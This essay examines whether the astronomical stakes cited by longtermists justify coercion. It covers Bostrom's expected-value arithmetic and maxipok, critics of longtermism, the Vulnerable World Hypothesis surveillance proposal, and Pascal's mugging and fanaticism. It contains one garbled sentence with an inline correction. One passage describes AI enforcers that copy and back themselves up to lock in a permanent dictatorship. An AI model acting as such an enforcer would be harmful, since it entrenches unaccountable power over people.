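# Astronomical stakes as a justification for coercive measures against catastrophe

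## How an enormous possible future becomes an argument for coercion

An existential catastrophe is the extinction of humanity or the permanent and drastic loss of its potential, and an existential risk is a risk of one. Common examples are nuclear war, engineered pandemics, runaway climate change and artificial intelligence that escapes human control. Since the early 2000s a small academic field has studied these risks together, and some of its best-known members hold that reducing them matters more than nearly anything else people could do. Their reason is the value of all the lives that could exist if no existential catastrophe happens, which philosophers call astronomical stakes.

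Critics reply that stakes of that size would excuse almost anything, including coercion. A coercive measure is a restriction that someone imposes by force or threat of penalty on people who have not consented to it. Quarantine orders, preventive detention and an air strike on another country's laboratory are coercive, while an appeal for donations is not. The distinction matters because much of the founding literature on existential risk concerns where to put money and research effort, which is a different question from what anyone may force others to do.

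### From three outcomes to a sum

The reasoning often starts with a comparison that the British philosopher Derek Parfit published in 1984. He described three outcomes, from best to worst: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit believed the difference between the second and third outcomes was "very much greater" than the difference between the first and second, though he thought most people would say the opposite.

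At today's population of about eight billion, counting deaths supports the common answer. The 99% war would kill some 7.9 billion people, and killing the survivors as well would add another 80 million. Parfit disagreed because of what the survivors might do next. The Earth should remain habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation is only a few thousand years old. If that whole possible history were a single day, he wrote, only a fraction of a second would have passed. The surviving 1% could have descendants and rebuild, but killing them too would end the rest of that history.

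Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who founded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, used expected value to quantify what is at stake in humanity's future. Expected value is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. By this measure, a one-in-ten chance of saving a thousand people is worth as much as saving a hundred for certain.

Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, supposed with Parfit that the planet has another billion habitable years, and added that it could sustain a billion people at a time. That makes 10¹⁸ years of human life. At about a century each, it makes 10¹⁶ lives, or ten thousand trillion. Now take some action that lowers the risk of existential catastrophe by a millionth of one percentage point, which is one chance in a hundred million:

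10¹⁶ lives × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives

By Bostrom's estimate, lowering the odds of catastrophe by an amount far too small to notice has the same expected value as saving a hundred million people. He considered this estimate conservative because it leaves out space settlement and minds that run on computers. Including computer minds raises his figure for possible future lives to 10⁵².

That sum does not yet include liberty, and adding it requires measuring its loss in the same units. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a year in detention is as bad as losing a year of life, and that a state detains a hundred million people for a year. The loss is a hundred million years, or about a million lives. On the 10¹⁶ figure, the detentions offset that loss if they cut the risk by one chance in ten billion. If detention is a hundred times worse than assumed, the required cut is still only one chance in a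 hundred million, the same millionth of a percentage point mentioned earlier.

*A Case Against Strong Longtermism*, an essay by a sympathetic critic, applies a similar test to money. (Strong longtermism is the view that effects on the far future matter most.) The critic uses an estimate of 10²⁴ future lives and takes the lives saved per dollar by the best health charities as the benchmark. On those figures, it would be cost-effective to give away the entire annual output of the United States to lower existential risk by 0.0000000000005%. The critic, who cares about existential risk and is broadly a consequentialist, calls it a mistake to set the bar that low.

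Bostrom summarised his conclusion as a rule he called maxipok: maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He distinguished it from maximin, an older rule that chooses the action with the best worst case. Since no action rules out extinction, a follower of maximin would have to plan as though it were coming, and might as well enjoy the time left. Maxipok instead focuses on the probability of catastrophe, which people can sometimes reduce.

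Bostrom also wrote that maxipok is "at best" a rule of thumb and "not a principle of absolute validity", since there are moral ends other than preventing existential catastrophe. He offered it to people acting out of "impersonal concern for humankind as a whole", and he had philanthropy in mind. Because altruism is scarce, it should go where it does the most good.

### The argument in six premises

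Getting from efficient philanthropy to a prison cell takes more than arithmetic. Written out in full, the case for any particular coercive measure needs six premises:

1. The future could hold vast numbers of good lives.
2. The value of those lives counts, and it sums, so that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one.
3. The measure lowers the risk of existential catastrophe by a knowable amount.
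4. One should act on expected value even when the probability is small.
5. Rights give way when enough is at stake.
6. Someone is entitled to enforce the measure.

The conclusion is that the government or person in question may impose the measure, and perhaps must. If N is the number of future lives, Δp the drop in risk, and C the harm to the people coerced, measured in lives, then premises 1 to 4 imply that the measure is worth having whenever N × Δp is greater than C. Premises 5 and 6 are needed to get from there to the claim that this particular government or person may impose it. The argument depends on all six premises, so a critic needs to refute only one.

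Bostrom argued that the future could be vast, but he simply assumed that value adds up across lives. "Let us suppose", he wrote, that lives usually have positive value, that this value can be summed, and that it depends neither on when a life occurs nor on whether the person already exists. He declined to settle the underlying dispute in moral philosophy and noted that one could relax these assumptions. Many philosophers would reject them. If failing to create a happy person wrongs or deprives nobody, the number of lives at stake falls to roughly the eight billion people alive now. That is still a lot of lives to protect, but the case for coercion returns to the ordinary scale of public emergencies.

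The knowable amount in premise 3 looks to me-too easy to grant in the abstract and hard to supply in any real case.

[Correction: the sentence above is garbled and should read "Premise 3, the knowable amount, is easy to grant in the abstract and hard to supply in a real case."]

Bostrom reported that people who had examined the question typically put total existential risk this century at 10 to 20%, though he noted that such estimates rely heavily on subjective judgement. He thought much of the danger comes from speculative scenarios to which no rigorous method can assign a precise probability. But he argued that a risk can be hard to measure without being negligible, just as someone who can't tell whether a cave holds a hungry lion should still stay out of it.

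That is good advice for someone deciding where to walk, but it is much less help to someone who wants to force other people away from the cave, who has to show that the coercion would lower the risk. A planner who justifies mass detention by a one-in-ten-billion reduction in risk has to know that the detentions don't raise it by two in ten billion. Bostrom suggested that saving a billion lives would almost certainly matter more through its indirect effect on existential risk, "positive or negative", than through the lives saved. If even the direction of that effect is uncertain, so is the direction of the effect of imprisoning a hundred million people.

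Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe covers more than extinction. On his classification, a stable global regime that blocked further technological change for good would count as permanent stagnation. A follower of maxipok therefore has a reason, within the theory, to fear coercive institutions that nobody could later dismantle. That reason doesn't apply to temporary measures, however brutal, if humanity could recover from them.

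Premise 4 is uncontroversial when the probabilities are ordinary, and safety planners routinely multiply harms by probabilities. People start to object when the probability is tiny but the payoff is so large that the product still outweighs the alternatives, as in the astronomical argument.

Premise 5 moves from claims about value to a claim about what people may do to one another. A donor who prefers pandemic research to malaria nets coerces no one. Many moral theories include side constraints, limits on how people may be treated that hold even when breaking them would produce more good. Strong longtermists similarly distinguish which option is best from what one ought to do. A defender of coercion can deny that side constraints exist, or can adopt threshold deontology, on which they hold until enough is at stake. With 10¹⁶ lives at stake, it seems any finite threshold could be met, provided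 the threshold counts expected lives. A threshold deontologist could instead require that the disaster be probable.

Premise 6 gets the least attention. Even if some restriction would be justified, that does not settle who may enforce it, just as a correct tax bill does not entitle your neighbour to collect the tax. It remains open whether a legislature, a president, an international body or a worried individual may enforce the restriction.

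### Three charges

Several critics have warned that this reasoning permits atrocities. The philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist, made the case in Current Affairs' *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (2021). A few months later, Singer (2021) repeated the warning and credited Torres in *The Hinge of History*, an essay that Common Dreams (2021) republished. Peter Singer's support mattered because his utilitarian ethics had helped inspire effective altruism, the philanthropic movement in which longtermism developed. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp wrote *Democratising Risk* (2021) from inside the field, Cremer at Bostrom's institute and Kemp at a Cambridge centre for existential risk. The philosopher Alice Crary drew on Torres and Singer in *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (2023). The four works therefore represent one shared line of criticism rather than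 four independent findings.

Critics tend to conflate three charges. The first is that proponents recommend coercion, which quotations could establish. The second is that their premises imply coercion, which requires a valid argument. The third is that these premises will lead believers to coercion, which requires evidence about how people behave.

The evidence about what proponents recommend comes from a small number of texts. Torres wrote in Current Affairs that some longtermists had proposed constraints on what one may do for the far future, while Bostrom had argued for keeping pre-emptive violence and global surveillance available as options. In their expanded version, Cremer and Kemp (2024) cited Bostrom's view that a country's decision to develop an extinction-level technology outside treaty control could justify infringing its sovereignty. They also cited his later proposal of worldwide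 surveillance against inventions that would let small groups devastate civilisation. These passages do concern coercion, but they come only from Bostrom and are conditional on particular kinds of technology.

The critics do not accuse the whole field. Singer said he was not suggesting that current proponents would accept atrocities. Crary acknowledged that not all longtermists contemplate extreme or violent action, and Cremer and Kemp said that most believers do not intend to justify abhorrent acts. Anders Sandberg, a longtime colleague of Bostrom's, went further in Farsight's *Treacherous Utopia*: "I have never encountered any longtermist who condones violence." Sandberg knew the community well, but this is one insider's recollection, and coercion also includes measures that injure nobody, such as compulsory tracking devices.

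Crary argued most directly that this reasoning implies extreme measures. If a fractional improvement in the odds of survival is so great an achievement, she wrote, it "would justify almost any means, however seemingly callous or appalling". Singer wrote of "a rationale for doing almost anything". Torres took Bostrom's larger figures to mean that "the morally right thing is obviously to sacrifice billions of living human beings" for a tiny reduction in risk.

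That last step does not follow from Bostrom's comparison alone. He compared the expected value of a tiny reduction in risk with the value of saving a billion lives, both of which are goods one might provide. Killing a billion people to obtain the reduction is a different act, and only someone who already accepts premise 5 will treat killing them as equivalent to failing to save them. An example from Torres has the same problem. It draws on a calculation by the Oxford philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill that, with 10¹⁴ lives to come, cutting extinction risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth a million lives. Torres imagined them facing two buttons, one that saves a million living people and one that slightly raises the chance that the future people will exist, and concluded that they would have to flip a coin. Many readers will find that repellent, but pressing either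 button would not coerce anyone.

The charge is much stronger against a consequentialist who recognises no rights at all. Such a person already accepts premise 5, and can resist only by disputing the facts, the use of expected value or the authority of the enforcer. Bostrom's caveat that maxipok is not absolute helps only if some of the "other moral ends", such as not imprisoning the innocent, can't be weighed on the same scale as 10¹⁶ lives. Otherwise the lives far outweigh them. Crary identified a real gap when she complained that even longtermists who oppose extreme measures offer "frighteningly few safeguards".

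In 2026, Bostrom replied to a critic of his newer paper, which took the standpoint of people already alive. He wrote that his earlier work, including the 2013 paper, had mostly explored what follows from "a mundane impersonal perspective", which he called even further out of step with how humanity makes governance decisions. He saw value in working out the consequences of various theoretical positions, especially those with a distinguished pedigree. This explanation fits the phrase "let us suppose" in the 2013 paper, and working through opposed starting points makes him look less like a zealot for either. It fits less well with a title that calls existential risk prevention a global priority, or with the advice that "we would do well to focus" on it. It also answers only the charge that he recommended coercion, and does not show that the implications of the premises he explored are harmless.

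The most alarming charge, and the hardest to test, concerns what believers might do. Torres found in longtermism "all the ingredients necessary for a genocidal catastrophe" and, in *Against longtermism*, called it "quite possibly the most dangerous secular belief system in the world today". The Swedish scholar Olle Häggström had earlier worried about political leaders who took Bostrom's argument to heart. Singer pointed to the Nazis' Thousand-Year Reich and to Marx's vision of communism, which gave Lenin and Stalin a justification for their crimes, although Marx never contemplated a regime that would terrorise people in his name.

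Sandberg replied that any ideology can turn dangerous. Religion has led to religious wars, he said, and the search for justice and solidarity led to the Gulags, yet nobody concludes that people should give up on justice. He has a point, because a list of utopian movements that killed people omits the movements with equally grand visions that killed nobody, so it can't show how often such visions lead to killing. But the critics have also identified a feature that most causes lack, which is an end of nearly unlimited value. Such an end sets no natural limit on the measures it could justify, and a leader who wants an excuse can use it without believing in it.

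Cremer and Kemp focus on that kind of misuse, arguing that the logic "could be easily co-opted". They describe a "Stomp Reflex", in which governments respond to a disaster by using emergency powers to reassert their authority. One study they cite found that natural disasters killed more people where executives used more emergency provisions, even after controlling for the disaster's size and severity. The correlation may not be causal, because badly run states may both use such powers more and lose more lives. Their closest precedent is nuclear war, an existential threat that governments have already had to manage. In the United States, that threat led to a system that gave the president sole authority to order a launch and to secrecy on a new scale, with doubtful benefits for safety.

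Singer favoured ways of reducing extinction risk that also help people alive now, such as providing schooling and reducing poverty. Cremer and Kemp wanted citizens' assemblies to examine proposals before anyone acts on them. They thought it "vanishingly unlikely" that a diverse group would entertain sacrificing a billion living people for an infinitesimal gain. They may be right about a sacrifice that large, but their own example of nuclear launch authority comes from an elected government, so ordinary elections are evidently not the safeguard they have in mind.

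## Universal surveillance to stop one person destroying a city

The worldwide surveillance that Cremer and Kemp criticized Bostrom for comes from his paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He described the measure in enough detail, including its price, for readers to test premise 3, the claim that coercion would lower the risk by a knowable amount.

### The urn and the easy bomb

Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which he attributed to luck rather than wise policy. People can't put a ball back, because they can't un-invent a technology.

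To show what a black ball might be like, Bostrom imagined that one fact about physics were different. A real atomic bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to produce, and only nine states have nuclear weapons. In his "easy nukes" scenario, anyone could cause a nuclear explosion by sending a current through a metal object between two sheets of glass. The physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, sees the danger and tries to keep it secret. But he can't persuade many colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why, and telling them spreads the secret.

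A government ban would work little better. The United States could close its physics departments, but the expelled students would wonder what the danger was, and some would work it out. Scientists abroad would also make the discovery. Police could confiscate window panes and batteries, but broken glass would still be everywhere, and some people would have hidden their batteries in time.

Deterrence fails because some people don't care about the penalty. Bostrom thought it plausible that more than one person in a million would use a weapon that could destroy a city, even if they would suffer greatly for it. He called these people the "apocalyptic residual", and their motives could include hatred, revenge, delusion or a wish to see what happens. More caution among scientists would not stop them, nor would a risk assessment that no one acted on.

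Bostrom also doubted that reforming the would-be destroyers would help much. If one person with the weapon can end civilisation, the danger lasts until nobody is willing to use it. Other weapons might take hundreds of attackers, and nobody knows in advance which kind will be invented. He therefore spread his uncertainty about the number of attackers needed evenly over several orders of magnitude, and guessed that halving the number of willing users would cut the risk by only 5 or 10%. He thought that giving up technological progress altogether would itself be an existential catastrophe.

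The vulnerable world hypothesis is the claim that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom called the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing crimes, no institution can reliably make states cooperate, and people have a wide range of motives, including a few apocalyptic ones.

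By devastation he meant something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population (1.2 billion people today), or a fall of more than half in world GDP lasting over a decade. He set the bar below extinction because he thought that even people suspicious of surveillance would accept much more of it to prevent disasters on that scale. The argument therefore doesn't need astronomical stakes, and could persuade someone who gives no weight to people who don't yet exist.

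### The High-tech Panopticon

If bans and threats won't work, the remaining option is to catch attackers while they prepare. Bostrom imagined a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, fitted with cameras and microphones. He chose the Orwellian name as a reminder of how governments might use the device. Software interprets the sound and video in real time and sends anything suspicious to a monitoring station, where a "freedom officer" reviews it. The officer can question the wearer over an audio link, ask for a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. People who ignore repeated warnings may face arrest. Wearers may take the tag off only where other sensors cover them.

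To protect some privacy, the system blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces until an investigator needs them. Other software and other people monitor the officers for abuse.

Bostrom calculated that monitoring everyone on Earth would take less than 1% of world GDP if the cost fell to around $140 per person per year, or about $1.1 trillion a year for eight billion people. He thought the system might even save money at that price, because it would also prevent ordinary crime. He gave the $140 as a condition ("if the cost falls to"), not as an estimate of what the tags would cost to run.

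He claimed that comprehensive surveillance, together with his second proposal, stronger global governance, would protect against a wide range of black balls, and that this is "a considerable reason in favor" of both. He added that the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He named several dangers, including despots made safe from rebellion and majorities able to impose their views on every part of life, but deliberately left them out of the evaluation, saying that an overall verdict was beyond the scope of the paper. He did not recommend building the surveillance system, although critics often write as if he had.

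Bostrom wrote that a general ability to cope with cheap weapons of mass destruction would require real-time surveillance of the whole world. In some scenarios, the surveillance would have to be in place before anyone invents the weapon. A blogger might explain how to misuse a new laboratory result, leaving governments only hours or days to react, but a reliable monitoring system takes years to build. He therefore considered building the system early and keeping it on standby.

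The strength of the reason depends on a probability that nobody knows. Bostrom called the truth of the hypothesis an open question, though he thought it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The physicist Michael Nielsen agreed. His *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023) describes an imaginary planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands of magnesium grains, each with a thin inert coating. Its inhabitants would never have seen a fire, but once they understood enough chemistry to make some oxygen and an intense spark, one of them could set the whole surface alight. Nielsen had done only basic checks on the chemistry. The example shows that a civilisation could be vulnerable without having any reason to suspect it, but not how likely it is that ours is vulnerable. Nielsen also noted that the hypothesis can't be tested in the usual way, since it concerns all possible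 future technologies.

### Eight thousand attackers and eight million suspects

Suppose the hypothesis is true and everyone is wearing a tag. If one person in a million is a would-be attacker, a population of eight billion contains 8,000 of them. Bostrom gave no error rates for the software, so the rates below are only illustrative. If the software wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent people, it flags about eight million of them, or a thousand for every attacker. At 0.01%, it flags about 800,000, or a hundred for every attacker. To flag only one innocent person per attacker, it would have to wrongly flag no more than one person in a million.

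Attackers are so rare that even a tiny error rate produces far more false suspects than real ones. Better software changes this ratio but doesn't remove the problem. If the software wrongly flagged 0.1% of wearers every day, the stations would receive eight million false alarms daily, and the average person would cause one about every three years.

Bostrom's staged design reduces the harm to innocent people. A flag leads first to an officer watching a screen, and perhaps to a question over the audio link. If the officers cleared 99% of the innocent people flagged in the first example, 80,000 would remain, or ten per attacker, and many of them could explain themselves in a minute. A thousand brief conversations per attacker might be acceptable to save a city, if one accepts the tags in the first place. The same thousand-to-one ratio would be far worse if a flag led straight to preventive detention,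 which Bostrom also discussed.

Missed attackers are a harder problem. A system that caught 99% of the 8,000 attackers would miss 80. In the easy nukes scenario, that could mean 80 ruined cities instead of thousands, so an imperfect system would still prevent most of the destruction. With a pathogen that kills billions after a single release, missing 80 attackers is hardly better than missing all 8,000. To bring the expected number of misses below one, the system would have to miss fewer than one attacker in 8,000. Engineers can usually reduce misses by lowering the threshold for flagging someone, but that also flags more innocent people.

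Attackers would also adapt by looking for behaviour that fools the software, and some would apply for jobs as freedom officers. If governments came to believe the system caught everyone, they might spend less on vaccines and emergency planning, and a single failure would then do more damage.

### The same stakes on the other side

The most serious objection is that universal surveillance could destroy the same vast future value that its defenders cite to justify it. A government that can see everything its citizens do can also see every attempt to organise against it. If that government ruled the world and nobody could ever remove it, humanity would permanently lose most of its potential. MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond Existential Risk*, counted a permanent global totalitarian regime as an existential catastrophe, even though everyone survives it.

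With N future lives at stake, a fall of Δp in the risk of extinction is worth N × Δp lives. Now let q be the amount by which surveillance raises the chance of permanent tyranny, and L the share of the future's value that such a tyranny would destroy. The expected loss is N × q × L. Surveillance is worth having only if

N × Δp > N × q × L, which is the same as Δp > q × L

The number of future lives, N, cancels out when the risk of extinction is weighed against the risk of permanent tyranny, so the result is the same whether the future holds ten thousand trillion lives or only a few billion. Suppose that surveillance lowers the risk of extinction by one percentage point and that a permanent tyranny would destroy 90% of the future's value. Surveillance then does more harm than good if it raises the chance of that tyranny by more than about 1.1 percentage points, but nobody can estimate either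 probability that precisely.

This counts against the view that astronomical stakes settle the matter, but it gives no new weight to the liberty of people alive today. The burden of wearing a tag for a lifetime is still negligible in a sum this large.

Bostrom's bar for devastation is lower than his bar for existential catastrophe. A disaster that kills 1.2 billion people counts as devastation, but it is not an existential catastrophe if humanity recovers, whereas an unending tyranny is. A follower of maxipok should therefore worry more about a small chance of the tyranny than about a much larger chance of the disaster. The lower bar makes the case for surveillance easier to accept for people who care mostly about the present, and harder for those who care mostly about the far future.

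MacAskill and Assadi went further and rejected maxipok itself. In their main example, terrorists with advanced bioweapons pose a 1% risk of extinction this century. A strong world government would remove the risk, but it would also permanently entrench more authoritarian control and less diversity, making the future 5% less valuable at all times. They split the effect of any action into two parts:

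change in expected value = (Pₓ − P_b) × K_b + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K_b)

Here P is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and K is the expected value of the future if humanity does avoid it. The subscript x marks the action and b marks the baseline of doing nothing. If K_b is 1, the world government gains (1 − 0.99) × 1 = 0.01 from greater safety and loses 1 × (1 − 0.95) = 0.05 from a worse future. The net loss is 4% of the future's potential value, or 400 trillion lives on Bostrom's conservative figure of 10¹⁶. Maxipok still favours the world government, because a loss of 5% is too small to count as an existential catastrophe. Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the paper, describes this result as "saving the world in a way that makes it worse".

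Maxipok would be a safe guide if nearly all futures were either close to the best possible or close to worthless, because then only the odds between the two would be worth changing. Bostrom had suggested that many good enough civilisations would move towards the best path over time. MacAskill and Assadi replied that a dictator might learn what is morally valuable and not care. Rival groups might also divide up the resources of space, with some using their share well and others badly, which would leave the total value somewhere in the middle. MacAskill and Assadi also argued that even if value has an upper limit that any decent surviving civilisation would nearly reach, it has no matching lower limit, so bad futures could still differ enormously.

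Their figures of 1% and 5% are stipulated, and one invented case does not refute a rule of thumb. Following maxipok might still lead to better decisions on average, if people can recognise threats of extinction more easily than they can recognise institutions that would make the future slightly worse. But the example shows that a measure can satisfy maxipok and still be a mistake by the standards of someone who cares only about the long-term future. That seems a real possibility for universal surveillance.

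All this assumes that a regime could last. Past dictatorships have fallen because the ruler died, subjects rebelled, officials defected or a foreign power intervened. MacAskill and Assadi argued that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people across intellectual work, might remove all these threats to a regime. Digital enforcers could copy themselves exactly, keep backups in many places and check their goals against the originals. A dictator who was secure for only ten years could use those years to develop the means to stay for another twenty, and might acquire such AI within that time. MacAskill and Assadi thought some kind of permanent "lock-in" this century was at least as likely as extinction. Both their estimate and the estimates of extinction risk used to justify surveillance are judgements, not measurements.

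Surveillance could also add to the danger it is meant to prevent. Milan Ćirković, an astronomer in Belgrade, argued in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that totalitarianism itself creates people who want to destroy civilisation. He named the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, an astrophysicist who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. Ćirković feared that more surveillance would radicalise more people, and that the growing threat would then seem to justify still more surveillance.

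His main illustration is fictional, and he offered no data on how many people such regimes radicalise. Bostrom's own estimate also limits the objection. If halving the apocalyptic residual would lower the risk by only 5 or 10%, doubling it should raise the risk by a similarly modest amount. A surveillance system could offset that increase if it caught nearly every attacker, but not if many people hated it and it caught only some attackers.

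The government's motives matter at least as much. To prevent catastrophes for centuries, it would have to stay in power for centuries, so it would have reason to treat opponents as a threat to human survival and to develop dangerous weapons for its own use. A government able to prevent a disaster may also choose not to. Many governments could stop subsidising fossil fuels tomorrow, but don't. Bostrom conceded part of this. He noted that the bloodiest wars between states depended on the modern state's control over its own population, and thought it equally plausible that stronger domestic surveillance would make such wars more or less likely.

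### Safeguards and narrower controls

Bostrom accepted that a system on standby would be a "system for turnkey totalitarianism". He replied that a well-designed project begun in calm times might forestall a worse one that a frightened government would begin in a crisis, and that even if the project raised the overall risk of totalitarianism, the protection might be worth it. The first reply is a reasonable guess about politics. The second is true only if Δp is greater than q × L, and he gave no figures for either side.

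Bostrom also suggested that designers could make the system hard to abuse through what he called "structured transparency". The system would run only if several independent parties gave permission, and each official would see only the information the task required. Those parties might include courts, which have already ruled on much smaller surveillance programmes. He saw no fundamental technical barrier to a system that was effective and "somewhat resistant" to misuse, but left open how likely anyone was to achieve it.

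Nielsen doubted that the Panopticon's benefits would outweigh its harms, but he wanted researchers to try to design "provably beneficial surveillance". He meant surveillance with very strong guarantees, some of them mathematical, that it would detect catastrophic threats while leaving people at least as free as they are now. He was struck by how little harm Apple, Google and the US National Security Agency seemed to have done, given how much they know about individuals. He also thought surveillance could be much improved, because most surveillance agencies have developed with little outside oversight and often face no competition.

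The comparison is only somewhat reassuring, because Apple answers to courts and legislatures, and its customers can buy another phone. A worldwide system with a legal monopoly on watching people would have to recreate all of those checks internally and keep them working after the people who designed them had died. Nielsen did not claim to know how to do this.

Narrower controls avoid much of the difficulty of universal surveillance. Bostrom proposed that governments could restrict DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored companies that make DNA to order, instead of letting anyone buy a synthesis machine. Governments could also check the backgrounds of staff in certain laboratories, license amateur biologists and keep better track of dangerous materials. A new weapon might at first require rare skills and equipment, so screening a few people could provide several years of protection.

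Screening a smaller group does not by itself improve the base rate. Suppose a state screens 100,000 laboratory workers with a test that wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent people. If one worker in a million is an attacker, the state should expect to flag about 100 innocent people and find 0.1 attackers, so there are still a thousand false alarms for each attacker found. But the burden falls on a hundred people who chose a sensitive profession, and the penalty may be no worse than losing access to a laboratory freezer. If the screening is abused, a later government can abolish it.

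Defensive technologies such as cheap vaccines, good masks and clean indoor air offer another way to make a pathogen much less deadly, without monitoring people at home. The better reply for a defender of surveillance is that a defence has to reach billions of people before one attacker uses the weapon. A defender can also reply that a technology with a cheap and effective antidote was never a black ball, but that makes the need for surveillance partly a matter of definition.

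Ćirković wanted researchers to map how technologies depend on one another so that they could identify dangerous ones before anyone invented them. This would help governments choose which few activities to control. It would also recreate Szilard's dilemma, because a map of undiscovered weapons would be just as useful to people who wanted to build them.

Bostrom thought it might be prudent to begin with partial measures such as laboratory checks, but he warned that they would cover only some threats and perhaps only for a time. They would do nothing against a bomb made from glass, metal and a battery. He saw no general alternative to watching everyone to stop a weapon like that, and nobody has found one since.

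## A vanishingly small chance of saving trillions of lives

A government might know exactly how much a measure would lower the risk, and the reduction might be tiny. According to premise 4, one should act on expected value even when the probability is small, so the government should still go ahead if enough lives depended on the result. Philosophers usually test this premise with a story about a robbery.

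### The mugger and the minister

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, first told the story in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). A stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are a notation for enormous numbers. 3↑↑3 is 7,625,597,484,987, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents containing that many threes. The mugger's number has four arrows. Because it takes only six characters to write, the stakes can grow much faster than the story loses plausibility. Even a probability with as many zeros after the decimal point as the Bible has letters would leave an expected death toll that far outweighs five dollars. Yudkowsky would sooner have questioned his grasp of rationality than paid, but he could not satisfactorily explain why.

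Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal’s mugging*, replaced the threat with an offer. His mugger has forgotten to bring a gun, so he promises the philosopher Blaise Pascal a magical reward for his wallet. The money in it is worth one happy day to Pascal, who puts the chance that the stranger can and will deliver at one in 10 quadrillion (10⁻¹⁶). The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days:

10¹⁸ days × 10⁻¹⁶ = 100 days

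Pascal would be trading one day for an expected hundred. He maximises expected value and puts no upper limit on how good an outcome can be, so he hands over the wallet.

An interior minister could face the same calculation with other people's freedom at stake instead of a wallet. Suppose an adviser reports that detaining a million people for a year has a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving humanity's future, about the chance of tossing 40 heads in a row. If there are 10¹⁶ future lives at stake, and a year in detention again counts as a lost year of life, the expected gain and the loss are both about 10,000 lives. With any larger estimate of the number of future lives, the calculation favours detention.

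The minister could reply that the detentions are just as likely to doom humanity as to save it. That reply works only if the two chances are exactly equal. As Yudkowsky noted, with stakes this large, even a tiny difference between them would dominate the decision.

The trick doesn't need magic either. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (Balfour, 2021) gives a version set in a pub, where the mugger wants a pint and appeals to plausible facts about the long-term future and realistic guesses about how everyday actions might affect it.

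Fanaticism is the view that for any guaranteed good, and any chance above zero, no matter how small, some prize is large enough to make that chance of winning it better than the guaranteed good.

### Bostrom's larger sum

Bostrom had used numbers of this kind in earnest in his 2013 paper on existential risk. He took his larger estimate of 10⁵² future lives and gave it only a 1% chance of being correct:

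10⁵² lives × 0.01 = 10⁵⁰ lives

He then imagined lowering existential risk by "one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point". That is 10⁻⁹ × 10⁻⁹ × 10⁻², or 10⁻²⁰, roughly the chance of tossing 66 heads in a row:

10⁵⁰ lives × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰ lives

The paper gives a smaller figure, a hundred billion times the value of a billion lives, or 10²⁰ lives. Bostrom's inputs therefore yield ten billion times more than he stated. The slip doesn't affect his argument, because even the lower figure is more than ten billion times the number of people now alive. On either figure, a measure with this tiny effect would be worth imprisoning everyone on Earth for life.

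### 2,750 bargains

The obvious answer is to ignore chances that small. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, showed why this is harder than it looks. Their story begins at a deathbed, where God hands over a ticket good for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that is good for ten years but slightly less likely to work, then for one that is good for a hundred years, and so on. In their telling, each trade cuts the probability by 0.1%, and there are 50,000 trades. With a cut of 1% each time, the slide is quicker:

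| Trades accepted | Chance that the ticket works | Years of happy life if it does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | certain | 1 |
| 1 | 99% | 10 |
| 69 | about 50% | 10⁶⁹ |
| 459 | about 1% | 10⁴⁵⁹ |
| 2,750 | about one in a trillion | 10²⁷⁵⁰ |

Each trade looks worth taking, because it makes the prize ten times larger and barely lowers the chance of winning it. But anyone who accepts all 2,750 trades gives up a guaranteed year of life and will almost certainly die that night.

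Beckstead and Thomas called accepting every trade recklessness, which is nearly the same as fanaticism. Refusing one of the trades, no matter how much the devil adds to the prize, is timidity. The only other alternative is to deny transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Someone could then approve of every trade and still prefer the first ticket to the last. That person risks paying a little at each step only to end up with the ticket they started with.

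Timid theories can have implausible implications even when no probability is tiny. Beckstead and Thomas imagined a raffle with a 10% chance of setting off a mechanism that saves 1,000 lives. An engineer offers to make it save 10,000, except that in 1% of the cases where it goes off it will save only 999. A second change raises the 10,000 to 100,000 and lowers the 999 to 998. After a thousand such changes, the mechanism has a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ people and otherwise saves nobody. Each change was clearly an improvement, yet a timid theory can imply that the final version is no better than the original.

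Recklessness has its own problems. Consider the St Petersburg gamble, which pays 2 units of value with a probability of 1/2, 4 units with a probability of 1/4, 8 with a probability of 1/8, and so on without end. Each possible prize adds one unit to the expected value, so the total is infinite. A reckless player therefore prefers the gamble to any prize it could pay, and after winning one would want to give it back to play again. Beckstead and Thomas also showed that reckless people will give up any finite amount of value for any chance of an infinite good. Even if their descendants were nearly sure that infinite value was impossible, they would devote almost all their resources to looking for it instead of building a utopia.

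### Wilkinson's defence of the long shot

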